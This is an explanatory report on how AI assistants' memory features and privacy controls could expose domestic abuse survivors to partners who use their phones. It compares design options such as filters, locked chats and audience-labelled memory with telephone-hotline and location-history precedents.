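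A filter can also decide too early, before the user mentions the abuse. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a memory filter for assistants that can see the user's screen, but the version tested covers only the current turn. Suppose a woman asks what to pack for her sister's on the 14th and mentions the choking three messages later. A filter that judged each message alone would already have let the trip into memory. Xu and colleagues' filter excludes the whole conversation once it detects a protected subject. An assistant that writes to memory during the chat, as Claude now does, would also have to delete what it had already saved.

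Zaman and Hoque used Llama 3.3 to label their data and found that it worked in English, Hindi and Portuguese but not in Nigerian languages such as Hausa. A memory filter built on a similar model could fail in those languages too. Garimella asks whether more sensitive information gets into memory in languages other than English but hasn't tested it.

An audit that also relies on a language model may miss such a gap. If the filter and the auditor's model both fail to recognise a Hausa phrase for being beaten, ChatGPT saves the note and the audit counts it as harmless. The human check by Dash and colleagues wouldn't have caught this, because it covered only notes in English.

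Finally, a system may save a sensitive fact under a harmless heading. Zaman and Hoque give examples of memories, rewritten to protect users' identities, that present hardship as background. One records that the user lives in an area without public transport and has had their electricity disconnected. If a woman's husband had stopped paying the bill to punish her, a note that mentioned only the disconnection would not reveal the abuse. Similarly, a system could file "User is staying with her sister and prefers email to phone calls" under family and preferences. A filter that checked only the finished note would have nothing to detect, because the note leaves out the reason.

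### What a 95% filter means for one person

Suppose a filter catches 95% of disclosures, and a woman makes 20 of them over several months. If the errors are independent, the probability that it misses at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

She would have a 64% chance of having at least one disclosure saved, and one may be enough if it contains the address.

But a filter's errors aren't independent, because people tend to describe their situation much the same way each time. A filter that misses a woman's phrase for what her husband does will probably miss it again next week. It will also keep failing if she always writes in a language it handles badly.

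Suppose each survivor makes 20 disclosures. 90% of survivors write plainly, and the filter catches 99% of their disclosures. The other 10% write indirectly, and it catches 59% of theirs. The filter still catches 95% overall. A woman who writes plainly has an 18% chance that it will miss at least one of her disclosures. For a woman who writes indirectly, at least one miss is almost certain, and the average is eight. About 26% of all the women have at least one miss, compared with 64% if the filter caught 95% of disclosures from every woman, but most of the misses affect the few who write indirectly. A developer could truthfully advertise 95% in either case, and a survivor couldn't tell from that number which group she was in.

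### What an audit of abuse disclosures would need

Auditors can no longer rely on donated files. According to Zaman and Hoque, by September 2026 ChatGPT showed a memory summary by default instead of separate entries, and users' exported data no longer seemed to include the entries. An outside auditor would therefore have to plant disclosures and question the assistant, as Jarin and colleagues did.

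The planted conversations would have to be in more than one language and include controlling behaviour without violence, past abuse, indirect wording and plans that emerge over several messages. People who work with survivors should write or check them, because disclosures invented by a language model may be unusually easy to recognise. A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on these conversations alone, so the auditor would also need harmless ones that look similar, such as a novelist's notes about a violent husband or a family's move for a new job.

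After each conversation, the auditor should check separately for the violence, the flat and the date, since an assistant could leave out the violence but save the other two. The auditor should question the assistant as well as read the memory page, because Jarin and colleagues found that assistants also stored facts the page didn't show. Deleting the chats first helps to separate what is in memory from what the assistant can look up in old conversations. The auditor should also record the date of the test, the plan and the version of memory, since the companies changed all three products' rules or designs during 2026.

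An audit also needs enough conversations to detect rare failures. If a filter misses 1% of disclosures and its errors are independent, an auditor who plants 20 disclosures has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the auditor would need to plant about 300 and find no misses. The disclosures would have to vary, because repeating one sentence 300 times would only test whether the filter catches that sentence.

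Reaching that standard for five kinds of disclosure in four languages would take 6,000 conversations per assistant. Jarin and colleagues ran about 3,800 sessions across all five assistants, which took roughly 400 hours. A developer could run the larger test more easily because it can inspect its own memory store.

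## Memory controls, and who else can use them

ChatGPT and Claude both have settings pages where a survivor can see what the assistant remembers about her, correct it, delete it or stop the assistant from using it. Her husband can use most of the same settings if he has her unlocked phone. Stronger login security wouldn't prevent this, because the app on an unlocked phone is already signed in, as a poster explains in *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum.

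### Reading what the assistant remembers

According to Anthropic, the settings page lists what Claude remembers by topic, and she can open any topic to edit or delete it. If the sister's flat is listed, she can probably find it in under a minute, and so can her husband, even if he doesn't know what to search for.

ChatGPT users with the newer memory see a written summary, which they can correct by typing or by highlighting a passage. Where the option is available, they can go back to the older list of separate notes. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, another forum thread, one user calls the change "really disruptive" and says the explicit list was a large part of why they had stayed with ChatGPT. A survivor has a different reason to prefer the list, because the summary may leave out a date that ChatGPT can still use. On some plans the list also comes with a version history.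 If that history keeps earlier wordings, someone who looked there could still see a mention of the flat after she had removed it from a note.

OpenAI also suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers. In an ordinary chat, the answer is saved in the chat history, so a woman who checks whether ChatGPT knows about the flat may create another record of it. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI began letting users choose, when they start a temporary chat, whether it can use existing memories. If she allows this, she can ask her question without leaving anything in the history. Her husband can do the same without her finding any trace of his question.

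One forum post, *Feature Request*, proposes a PIN for memory as well as for chats. ChatGPT would require it before recalling memories, summarising the user or giving any reply that relied on stored information. That would stop ChatGPT from revealing the flat when the husband asked about the weekend. But users would also have to enter the PIN to get a dinner recipe whenever ChatGPT remembered that they were vegetarian, so most people would soon switch the feature off.

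### Deleting, pausing and resetting

Deleting a single memory is the most precise of these controls, though the conversation it came from stays until she deletes that separately. Claude users can tell Claude in a chat to forget something, and the change applies from the next conversation. But a request such as "Forget that I'm moving to my sister's on the 14th" becomes a message in the chat history, whereas using the delete button on the settings page adds no message.

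Pausing memory is less conspicuous than deleting it. While Claude's memory is paused, Claude keeps its existing memories but doesn't use them or add new ones. Conversations from that period stay out of memory even after she turns it back on. She could pause memory, ask about the packing list, delete the chat and turn memory back on, and the list of topics would look the same as before. Forgetting to delete the chat is riskier in ChatGPT, which may form memories from old chats once memory is on again.

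A reset deletes everything Claude remembers, including the separate memories of projects, and Anthropic says nobody can undo it. A survivor who isn't sure what Claude has remembered may want this. But her husband can also reset Claude's memory, and if she had allowed Claude to remember a series of incidents with dates, he could erase them in a few seconds.

He could also turn off the default that keeps sensitive topics out of Claude's memory. The setting is on the same page as the others, and if he changed it, Claude could start saving what she said about the abuse after that.

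### Asking the assistant not to mention something

ChatGPT's memory summary has a "Don't mention this again" option, which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information but leaves the original source in place. For the woman on the sofa beside her husband, this makes a question about the weekend less likely to bring up her sister. It also deletes nothing that he might notice is gone. But it may not prevent every reference, and one is enough for him to find out.

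She can use the source labels under ChatGPT's replies to open a source, mark it as irrelevant or delete the chat it points to. Claude links to earlier conversations and also lets her delete them. These labels are the easiest way for her to learn that the assistant is still using a detail from a forgotten chat.

The labels can also reveal what a reply only hints at. If ChatGPT suggests three cafés an hour away, her husband may only be puzzled, but a label underneath could lead him to the conversation about the flat. A missing label doesn't prove that ChatGPT didn't use memory, because OpenAI says sources may not show every factor that shaped a reply. ChatGPT leaves the labels out of conversations shared by link.

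### Notices about what was saved

Claude shows a notice in the chat the first time it declines to save something because it touches on a sensitive topic. The survivor learns from the notice that the rule exists and has worked at least once. Her husband could learn little more from it, since anyone who can read the notice can usually read the conversation around it.

After that first notice, she can't tell from Claude's silence whether it recognised her next disclosure and left it out of memory, or didn't recognise it and saved it as an ordinary fact. She has to open the settings page to find out. If Claude showed a notice after every exclusion, she would know, but a message about sensitive topics would also appear on her screen each time she asked for help.

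If users choose to include sensitive topics, Claude shows a notice above the message box each time it saves one. Versions of the mobile app too old to display this notice don't save sensitive topics, so Claude shouldn't save a recognised sensitive fact without telling whoever is using the app. If her husband had changed the setting, she might find out from this notice.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT notifies the user when it adds or updates a saved memory, which is a separate note. The memory summary can also change as ChatGPT draws on past chats, but OpenAI doesn't describe a notice for each of those changes.

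### Temporary chats and separate projects

A temporary chat protects a survivor from a partner who picks up her phone later, if she has left it without saving it. The chat doesn't appear in her history, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Claude's equivalent, the incognito chat, opens from a ghost icon at the top of a new conversation.

She has to choose it before she starts typing. Someone who opens an ordinary chat to ask what to pack for a few days away may not know she will mention the choking ten minutes later.

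She also loses the packing list when she leaves the temporary chat. If she saves the chat to keep the list, the chat becomes a regular one that ChatGPT can use for memory. Files she uploaded may also go into her file library.

Projects can keep information separate without deleting it. In a ChatGPT project with "project-only memory", ChatGPT can use other conversations in the project but doesn't carry their content into chats outside it. Since August 14, 2026, users have been able to apply this setting to many existing projects, though a change may not take effect for a few hours. A survivor could keep her plans in one project, and ChatGPT shouldn't draw on them when answering a question about the weekend in a chat outside it. But the project stays in the account, so her husband could still open it if he uses the account.

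### Locked chats

OpenAI's locked chats add a lock to that kind of separation. Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) described the feature on August 21, based on text in the code of the latest ChatGPT app for Android. OpenAI announced it on October 20 and began releasing it gradually to free and paying personal accounts on the web, phones and computers. The News International's *ChatGPT Locked Chats add pin protection for private conversations* also lists business and education accounts, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention.

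To lock a conversation, the user opens its menu, selects "Lock chat" and enters a four-digit PIN. ChatGPT moves the conversation into a project named "Locked chats" and removes its title and content from the regular history, pinned chats and search. The lock also covers files from the conversation. A lock would have helped Lindsey Hall's boyfriend, whose secret came out because she saw a chat title in the sidebar.

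A locked chat can use what ChatGPT already remembers from regular chats. New messages in the locked chat can inform other locked chats but not regular ones. A woman could therefore return to her plans for weeks without explaining them again, while a regular chat about the weekend would have no access to what she said in the locked chats. Project-only memory gives her the same two benefits, but without a PIN.

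But locking a conversation doesn't delete what ChatGPT has already saved from it. If she describes the flat on Monday and locks the chat on Tuesday, a note about the flat may still be in regular memory, and she has to delete it herself. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Locked Chats feature sounds great for privacy* advises people to lock a chat before discussing anything sensitive. She could start with a harmless question, then lock the chat before going on. If she later unlocks the conversation permanently, ChatGPT may use all of it for regular memory.

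#### Who can open the lock

Users can open locked chats with Face ID, Touch ID or "the device's unlock method", according to The News International. If that includes the passcode on her phone, a husband who knows it can open the chats without the PIN. She would need to check which methods her phone accepts before relying on the lock.

A husband trying to guess his wife's four-digit PIN would start with the children's birthdays, not work through all 10,000 possible values. Some abusers in the New York study by Freed and colleagues guessed passwords, and others demanded them under threat. If such a man sees the "Locked chats" project, he knows that his wife has hidden at least one conversation and can demand the PIN. Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN* reports that OpenAI mostly had other people in mind, such as a stranger in a public place or someone the user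 hands her phone to.

The lock can also stay open after she has finished. On a phone, access ends after a minute away from the locked section or the app, according to The News International's *ChatGPT Locked Chats*. Otherwise she should select "Lock now". TechRadar warns that a newly locked chat can remain open in its browser tab, and that other devices, such as a family computer that is still signed in, may show its title until they refresh. Any link she has shared to the conversation also keeps working until she deletes it.

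Someone who forgets the PIN can reset it, but ChatGPT then permanently deletes every locked chat and its files, so nobody can use a reset to read them. An abuser may be able to use one to destroy them, depending on what ChatGPT requires for a reset. Abusers in the New York study deleted evidence they found, so a woman who keeps a record of incidents in a locked chat should have another copy somewhere her abuser can't reach.

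### Changes that a partner may notice

The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) represents 56 coalitions against domestic violence in US states and territories. Its technology team, the Safety Net Project, wrote *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI*, which warns that some tools give unsafe advice that sounds human, and that most of them "quietly store" and sometimes share what people tell them. NNEDV leaves it to survivors to decide whether to use AI.

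Belle Torek, a lawyer and technology safety specialist at NNEDV, writes that advisers often tell survivors to avoid leaving digital traces. A banner on NNEDV's website suggests that visitors consider clearing their browser history if someone monitors their devices. But removing traces can attract attention too. Tabassum and colleagues warned that security steps can alert an abuser. They weren't writing about memory settings, but a husband who regularly checks his wife's assistant could notice a change there too.

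| What she does | What her husband might notice |
|---|---|
| Uses a temporary chat and leaves it unsaved | Nothing in the chat history |
| Deletes one memory | A missing entry, if he had read the list before |
| Pauses Claude's memory | The setting, if he looks while it is on pause |
| Pauses Claude's older memory | The setting, and a monthly recap that has disappeared |
| Resets Claude's memory | An empty list of topics |
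| Locks a ChatGPT conversation | A project named "Locked chats" |
| Adds a second ChatGPT account to her phone | Another account in the app's settings |

The last row covers a feature that OpenAI began releasing on October 30, 2026. Phone app users can stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them, and each account has its own chats and memory. A second account is convenient for a survivor keeping her plans separate, but if she stays signed in to both, her husband can switch as easily as she can, so signing out each time is safer.

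ChatGPT's security history, which OpenAI introduced on September 25, can help her find out whether someone else is signing in by listing the time, location and device of recent sign-ins. After she has moved out, an entry from the family computer would show her that he has been in the account. The same page could show him a sign-in from her sister's town. It wouldn't show her that he had used her unlocked phone, because the phone was already signed in.

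### Exposure to a court and exposure to a partner

None of these controls determines what a court can demand from the company. In 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and in 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted and to store them separately. *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* (Torek, 2025) explains that the order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted.

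In NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025), its president, Stephanie Love-Patterson, objected that the order created "real risks for exposure, misuse, or weaponization in court". Survivors ask chatbots about restraining orders, shelters and custody, and may believe that deleting a question erases it. Torek adds that chatbots aren't bound by the confidentiality rules that US law sets for federally funded victim services, which can't share identifying information without written consent. She wants companies to tell users when a legal duty may override deletion.

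OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, although it still had to keep data it had already set aside. Its 30-day deletion rule still has an exception for legal obligations, so another court order could require it to keep deleted chats again.

The order applied to copies on OpenAI's systems, so it did little to help a husband who had his wife's phone. A chat she deletes disappears from her account whether or not the company keeps a copy. Deleting the conversation about the flat could still protect her from him that evening, even though a court might have been able to obtain it a year later.

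Encrypting chats so that even OpenAI can't read them could limit what the company is able to hand over, but anyone holding the user's unlocked phone could still read them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that the company might have to produce people's most sensitive chats in a lawsuit, and that it planned to encrypt temporary chats, according to T3's *Just how private are your ChatGPT conversations?*. OpenAI has since said that its long-term plans include this kind of encryption, done on the user's own device.

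A divorce or custody case involves both kinds of exposure because the husband is the opposing party. Torek notes that parties to legal proceedings often use digital evidence to attack someone's credibility or fitness. A memory could be awkward evidence for a survivor because its software-generated wording may differ from what she said. If she once wondered whether she was overreacting, a summary might record that she doubts her own account of the abuse.

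A partner with access to the account may be able to get its data without going to court. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a setting for exporting an account's data, and Claude's exports include its memories. A list of memories takes a minute or two to read, but an exported copy would let the partner search everything later, even after the user had deleted the originals.

### How many people know about the controls

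There seems to be no published figure for how many people, or how many survivors, know about or use an assistant's memory controls. The 18 interviews by Kaleva and colleagues suggest that users often misunderstand deletion, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

*Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) draws on 2,909 Reddit posts from communities about companion chatbots. Some users complained that deletion didn't work, that the chatbot's memory persisted and that managing privacy fell to them. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "privacy", "memory" and "delete data", so the sample leaves out people who never thought about the subject. They treat the posts as evidence of what users experience and believe, and didn't check whether the apps had kept the data.

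In September 2026, OpenAI said that more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature let it use their connected health data without asking permission each time. It then made new health connections follow each user's general permission setting, which allows this by default. The figure is the company's own and covers people who had already chosen to connect their records, so it can't show how an abuse survivor would set an assistant's memory controls.

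Someone who looks for a setting she has read about may not find it. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory controls vary by plan, region and device, and Claude has two versions of memory with different deletion rules. So a support worker can't give every survivor the same instructions, and a leaflet from the spring of 2026 would already be wrong about both products. In September OpenAI began adding a Privacy Center to personal accounts, with explanations and links to settings. It may help a survivor who has time to read it on a phone that nobody else checks.

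## Ways to keep a disclosure out, and earlier products that did so

Memory settings help a survivor only if she knows about them and has time to use them. A developer could instead build the protection into the memory system, so that she doesn't have to do anything.

To compare the designs, suppose the woman has deleted the conversation about the packing list, so only memory can reveal her plan, and that the software recognised her message as a disclosure, which real filters sometimes fail to do. Her husband picks up her phone, asks for ideas for the weekend of the 14th, and then types "What do you remember about me?"

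| Design | What the husband would see | What the wife would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Never save | Nothing about the plan | Nothing, so she has to explain it again each time |
| Save only after opt-in | Nothing, unless someone has opted in | Nothing until she opts in |
| Ask at the moment | Nothing, if she said no | Whatever she agreed to save |
| Save with an expiry date | The flat and the date, until the note expires | The plan, until the note expires |
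| Save but never volunteer | Ordinary weekend ideas, then the flat when he asks what it remembers | The plan, whenever she brings it up |
| Separate protected store | A locked store, and its contents if he can open it | The plan, whenever she unlocks the store |
| Audience label | The flat and the date | The plan |

### What each design asks of her

Under a never-save rule, the assistant writes nothing about abuse to memory, even if the user asks it to. Claude already treats immigration status this way. Because no setting controls the rule, a survivor's abusive husband can't switch it off, but she can't either if she wants the assistant to know her history.

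Under an opt-in rule, the usual form of default exclusion, the assistant also saves nothing until the user allows it. A separate opt-in for abuse would avoid the problem with Claude's single setting for all sensitive subjects, but her husband could then see on the settings page that the switch for abuse was on.

The assistant could also ask whether to remember the choking when she mentions it. She would then be deciding about a particular fact and would know why she was being cautious that day. Asking "Should I remember that your husband chokes you?" would repeat the disclosure on the screen, so a neutral question such as "Save details from this chat?" is safer. But if the assistant asks only after sensitive messages, anyone who sees even the neutral question can tell what kind of chat this is. Asking after every chat would remove that clue, but most people would soon tap an answer without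 reading the question.

With an expiry date, the system deletes the note after a set time. If the note about her plan expired on the 14th, it would stay in memory during the days when her husband must not find it, and her new address would still be dangerous after she had moved. A much shorter limit, such as one day, would protect her better but save her very little explaining. If he opens the account once every seven days, at times unrelated to hers, a note that lasts one day has about a one in seven chance of being there when he looks, while he will always find one that lasts a week.

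A system could save the plan but use it only when the user raises the subject. Google's stated aim for Gemini is similar, to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data but discuss it if asked. This design suits the scene on the sofa, where she is typing and her husband is watching the screen, but it helps much less once he has the phone and can raise the subject himself. A developer would also have to decide what counts as raising it. "When is my sister free?" might be about the move or a birthday lunch. Models often mention irrelevant memories they have been given, so to enforce the rule reliably, the software would have to keep the note out of the model's input until the user raised the subject.

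A separate protected store keeps sensitive notes apart from ordinary memory and requires another check, such as a PIN, to open them. ChatGPT's locked chats work roughly like this. Of the seven designs, this one keeps the most information for a survivor while still making it harder for a husband who has her phone to read her plan. Its weakness is that he may notice the store and force her to open it. If every account came with a locked store, he at least couldn't infer anything about her from its presence.

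### Labelling each memory with its audience

The remaining design's published results look better than those of any filter. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) considers personal agents that hold private conversations with their owner and also talk to other people on the owner's behalf.

Suppose the woman has such an agent. On Monday it arranges the move in a group chat with her and her sister. On Tuesday it texts her husband about who will collect their daughter on Saturday. The move affects Saturday's arrangements, so a memory system that selects facts by relevance could well give the model the note about the flat when the agent writes to him.

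Liu's system labels each memory with its audience, the set of people present when the agent recorded it. Before each call to the model, the software checks who can see the current conversation. If V(C) is the set of people viewing conversation turn C, and Aud(m) is the audience of memory m, the software admits m to the model's input only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

A memory can appear only when everyone present already belongs to its audience. The note about the flat has the audience {wife, sister}. It can appear when the agent talks to the sister again, because she and the wife both belong to that set. It can't appear in the texts to the husband or in a group chat that includes him. If the software can't determine who is present, it assumes anyone might be and allows only public facts.

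The check doesn't depend on the model's judgment because it happens before the model receives any text, and the model can't mention a flat that isn't in its input.

A follow-up paper, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), extends the rule to memories that change over time:

Adm(C, t) = { m : Current(m, t) ∧ ∃A ∈ AuthSets(m, t) : V(C) ⊆ A }

Adm(C, t) is the set of memories the system may use in turn C at time t. Current(m, t) means that the system can trace memory m and all its sources, and that nobody has revoked, replaced, frozen or quarantined any of them. AuthSets(m, t) contains the original audience and any audiences that someone has since approved for that memory. At least one of these audiences must include everyone present.

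The system checks each approved audience separately and never merges them. Suppose the woman lets the agent discuss the flat with her lawyer. The memory now has two audiences, {wife, sister} and {wife, lawyer}. The agent can mention the flat to her sister or to her lawyer, but not in a conversation that includes both, because neither audience contains both of them. Merging the audiences would have allowed the agent to mention the flat in that conversation without anyone approving it.

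Summaries need a further rule, since one sentence can combine facts from several conversations. If the system can't keep the facts apart, only people in the audience of every source conversation can see the summary. A summary of one chat with the sister and another with the lawyer would therefore be visible only to the wife. If the system can't trace a summary's sources, it either doesn't create the summary or withholds it.

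#### What the tests found

Liu first tested the simpler rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, including attempts by one contact to extract facts that the agent had learned from another. No forbidden fact entered the model's input. The software fell back on public facts in all 16 cases that called for it.

For the second, much larger test, Liu generated 10,000 histories, again synthetic, of conversations among several people and checked the exact text assembled for the model. None of the 200,000 texts contained a forbidden item. Ordinary retrieval, which ignored audiences, exposed forbidden items in 82% of its texts.

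The labels also made retrieval more accurate. Each system could supply five memories, and Liu measured how much of the relevant, permitted information they contained. The labelled systems scored 0.30 higher than retrieval without labels on a scale from 0 to 1, because facts about other people no longer took up any of the five places. The advantage grew as Liu added more of these facts. Liu also expected the labels to reduce answers that attributed a fact to the wrong person, but there were too few such answers to confirm this, with none when labels were used and seven when they were not.

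The absence of leaks is not very surprising. Liu notes of the first test that a fixed membership check produces no leaks by construction, provided the software applies it everywhere. The experiments show that the implementation followed the rule on invented data, but they don't measure how often a real system would correctly identify the people in a conversation.

#### Why the label fails when he uses her account

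In the woman's case, the software fails to identify the people correctly. She told the assistant about her plan in a private chat, so the note has the audience {wife}, the narrowest label possible. When her husband types on her unlocked phone, the software identifies viewers by the account and lists only the wife. V(C) is therefore {wife}, which is contained in the note's audience, so the software admits the note.

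It would admit everything else as well. In both papers the owner belongs to every audience, so a conversation with the owner alone can draw on every current memory. Someone the system mistakes for the owner has more access than the sister, the lawyer or anyone else. Liu lists mistaken identity among the failures the design doesn't defend against.

Falling back on public facts wouldn't help, because the software does this only when evidence about the viewers is missing, outdated, weak or contradictory. None of these applies when the phone is signed in. A developer could require fresh proof, such as a fingerprint, before treating anyone as the owner. That would make the whole memory a protected store, as inconvenient as the memory PIN a user proposed on OpenAI's forum.

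Audience labels still help when the husband has his own identity in the system. If the agent texts him from his wife's account, there is a real risk that it will mention the sister's flat, and the labels would prevent that. They can't help when he and his wife appear to the system as one user.

### Calls to abuse hotlines

Telephone companies faced a similar problem before AI assistants did. An abuser who pays for a family phone plan can see on the bill that his wife called a domestic violence hotline. In the Safe Connections Act of 2022, the US Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, to consider keeping calls to such hotlines out of the records customers see.

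The FCC's *Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual Violence*, adopted in November 2023, requires phone companies to omit calls and texts to covered hotlines from "consumer-facing logs". These include paper bills, online lists and what a customer service representative reads out over the phone. The rule applies even when the customer asks for the log, so it still protects the caller if the person asking is the abuser. It overrides the legal duty to give customers their own call records when they request them.

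Phone companies must leave calls to numbers on a central list out of customers' call logs. They have to download the list every month and apply each update within 15 days. The FCC's staff make the final decision on which numbers belong, using a broad standard. An organisation's main number qualifies if callers can get more than a trivial amount of counselling on abuse there, even if most people call it for other reasons.

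The list is not public. The National Domestic Violence Hotline had argued that abusers could use it to interfere with survivors' calls. Instead of publishing the list, the FCC told its staff to explore a website where a survivor could check one number before dialling it.

Companies must still keep the calls in their internal records for as long as they normally would, so that police and courts can obtain this evidence even though it is hidden from an abuser.

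The rule has limits that a survivor might not expect. It doesn't cover the list of recent calls stored on her phone, because the FCC read the law as applying only to logs that phone companies control. A husband who picks up her phone could still find the call there. The rule also excludes business phone systems and most messages sent between users of the same internet messaging service.

It has also been slow to take effect. The original deadline for larger companies was December 5, 2024, but that month the FCC published the file format and moved the deadline to August 20, 2025, according to the law firm TLP's *WCB Releases Download Data File Specifications for the Domestic Violence Hotline Database* (2024). The deadline could be delayed again if the test version of the list was late, and it is unclear whether the duty is now in force.

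### Visits to shelters

Google made a comparable promise about Location History, an off-by-default feature that records where a user has been. In *Protecting people's privacy on health topics* (July 1, 2022), the company said it would delete records of visits to "particularly personal" places soon after the visits happened. Its examples included domestic violence shelters, abortion clinics and addiction treatment facilities.

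Google identifies sensitive visits automatically. It estimates where the phone is from sources such as GPS and Wi-Fi, then checks whether the place belongs to one of the sensitive categories. In May 2023 Google added that the estimate could be wrong inside a building, in a dense area or underground, and that visits to general hospitals might stay in a user's history. A woman who went to an emergency department after her husband choked her could therefore still have that visit in her history. Sensitive visits that a user had added or confirmed by hand might also stay, though Google said it would soon prevent this.

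Campaigners and journalists tested Google's promise to delete records of visits to abortion clinics. In August 2022 a staff member of the advocacy group Accountable Tech set up a new Android phone, accepted Google's default settings and travelled from Cleveland to a clinic in Pittsburgh. The group's report, *Post-Roe, Google’s Data Collection and Policies Could Endanger Those Seeking Abortions*, pointed out that the promise did not mention stored searches for a location.

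*The Washington Post* later sent reporters to abortion clinics in California and Florida. They found that Google didn't delete their visits "in any consistent way", according to IAPP's *Google found to inconsistently delete location data for abortion clinic visits*. Google also kept their searches about abortion. In some cases it recorded the clinic only by its neighbourhood's name.

Accountable Tech ran a further round of eight tests and found that in four of them Google had removed the clinic's name from the map but kept the route to it, according to the privacy group EPIC. Anyone could still work out the destination by following the route to its end. An assistant would make much the same mistake if it left out the choking but remembered the flat and the 14th.

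None of these tests involved a shelter, so they don't show how often Google deletes visits to shelters. A shelter might be harder to identify than a clinic if its address isn't public, because a system can match a visit only to a place listed in its data.

### Websites, exit buttons and chats kept by choice

In other products, the website's owner or the user identifies what is sensitive. The Brave browser lets site owners request that their site be left out of the browsing history. A shelter can make this request for every visitor, so the browser doesn't have to infer from the page's text that the site is sensitive. The method works only for sites whose owners make the request.

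A quick-exit button lets the visitor decide when to hide the page. She presses it when someone comes into the room, and the page changes to something harmless, such as a weather forecast. *AI's Next Safety Test* (D'Rosario, 2025), an article for the Australian think tank Per Capita, cites 2023 research by Turk and Hutchings that found these buttons common on domestic violence support sites.

The button hides what is on the screen at that moment. Unless it also clears the browser history, her husband can find the page there later. She also has to press the button before he sees the screen, and a page that changes abruptly as he walks in may look suspicious.

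D'Rosario wants AI assistants to have a quick-exit button that opens a neutral page and clears all traces of the session. He also proposes that companies leave sensitive conversations unindexed by default and keep them only if the user explicitly opts in. His example is a person who types "how do I leave safely?" and later finds the exchange in a sidebar that anyone using the device can open.

This also covers the chat history, so it would help even a survivor who deletes nothing. If the woman asked about her packing list and closed the app, her husband would find no conversation to read, but she would also lose the list unless she had chosen to keep it. If "unindexed" meant only that the app hid the chat while still storing it, she would need a way to reopen it, which he might use too.

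D'Rosario argues that the systems OpenAI used to improve ChatGPT's responses about mental health could also detect coercion and hide those chats. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 clinicians and reported up to 80% fewer undesired responses in such conversations. However, that figure measures how much ChatGPT's responses improved. It doesn't measure how reliably software recognises a disclosure, which is the difficult part of his proposal. He also asks companies to publish how often users seek help with domestic violence and coercive control, which would give outsiders some idea of how many people his proposal would affect.

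### What a list of numbers makes easy

These products differ mainly in how they know that something is sensitive.

| Product | What identifies the sensitive item | Who decides | What a partner might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline calls | The number dialled | The FCC's staff, for every customer | A call in the phone's own list that isn't on the bill |
| Google's shelter visits | An estimated location matched to a kind of place | Google | A route with no named destination |
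| Brave's history option | A request from the website | The site's owner, with the user's agreement | A period of browsing with no entry |
| Quick-exit button | The user pressing it | The user | A page that changes suddenly |
| Default exclusion from AI memory | Software's reading of the conversation | The developer, unless the user opts in | A notice, or an assistant that doesn't know something it was told |

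A hotline call is the easiest item to recognise because a telephone number is either on the list or not. Each record in the FCC's file has only an identification number, the ten-digit telephone number and the date the FCC added it. The phone company doesn't have to know what the caller said, or whether she called it abuse. Two companies with the same file should omit the same calls. If they miss a call because its number isn't listed, adding the number fixes the omission for every company that uses the file.

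A conversation has no field equivalent to a phone number, and no authority could publish a list of every sentence that discloses abuse. Software therefore has to interpret the text to apply the rule, and two filters may interpret it differently. A survivor could look up a hotline number before dialling it, but she would have to type her disclosure to find out whether a filter recognises it.

The same difference affects liability for mistakes. The Safe Connections Act protects phone companies from civil liability for mistakes if they update their copy of the list every 30 days, and the FCC doesn't expect them to verify the numbers. A regulator can check whether a company downloaded a file, but it would be much harder to write a similar protection for a company whose filter had misread a message.

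Broad rules also do less harm when they apply to phone bills than when they apply to AI memory. If the FCC includes a charity's main number, some calls about other matters will be missing from logs that the callers probably never read. People use what an AI assistant remembers, so they lose more when a broad rule keeps something out of its memory.

A developer could still borrow part of the method. Assistants often respond to disclosures of abuse by suggesting a hotline. If a reply contained the number of a known abuse hotline, software could keep the whole conversation out of memory without interpreting anything the user wrote. The developer would need its own list of hotlines, because the FCC allows only phone companies and certain government agencies to download its full file. This check would miss the woman who asks only for a packing list and gets a reply with no hotline number. When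 a reply did contain a listed number, an auditor could confirm that the conversation was kept out of memory as easily as they could check a phone bill.

### When the gap itself is noticeable

A visible gap in a record can reveal that there was something to hide. The FCC specified that "omit" means "completely exclude", so a company can't just blank out the number. Anyone who saw a 40-minute call to a withheld number on the bill would have reason to ask whom the survivor had called.

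Deleting an item after it has been visible can also reveal that something was removed. A husband can't notice the removal of a call that never appeared on the phone bill. Google promised to delete visits "soon after" they happened, so someone who checked the map often could see an entry and later find it gone. Excluding a disclosure from memory by default works like leaving the call off the bill. If the software never writes the note about the flat, the list of memories looks the same before and after the conversation.

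A default that applies to every account reveals less about a user than a setting she has changed herself. If no account stores disclosures of abuse unless its user opts in, a husband who finds none in the memory of his wife's assistant learns nothing about her from their absence.

The assistant's wording can also reveal that something is being withheld. If the husband asks about the sister's flat and the assistant answers, "I can't discuss that with you," he learns that there is something to discuss. In one part of Liu's first system, a direct lookup returns the same "not found" response whether an item doesn't exist or the viewer isn't allowed to see it. An assistant with a protected store would need to do this consistently, even when someone rephrased the same question several times.

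Different copies can also contradict one another. A husband who compares the phone's recent calls with the bill may notice that a call appears in only one of them. If he finds a transcript about the flat but nothing about it in the assistant's memory, he might conclude that his wife deleted it, even though the software left it out automatically. He would already have learned more from the transcript than from the missing memory.

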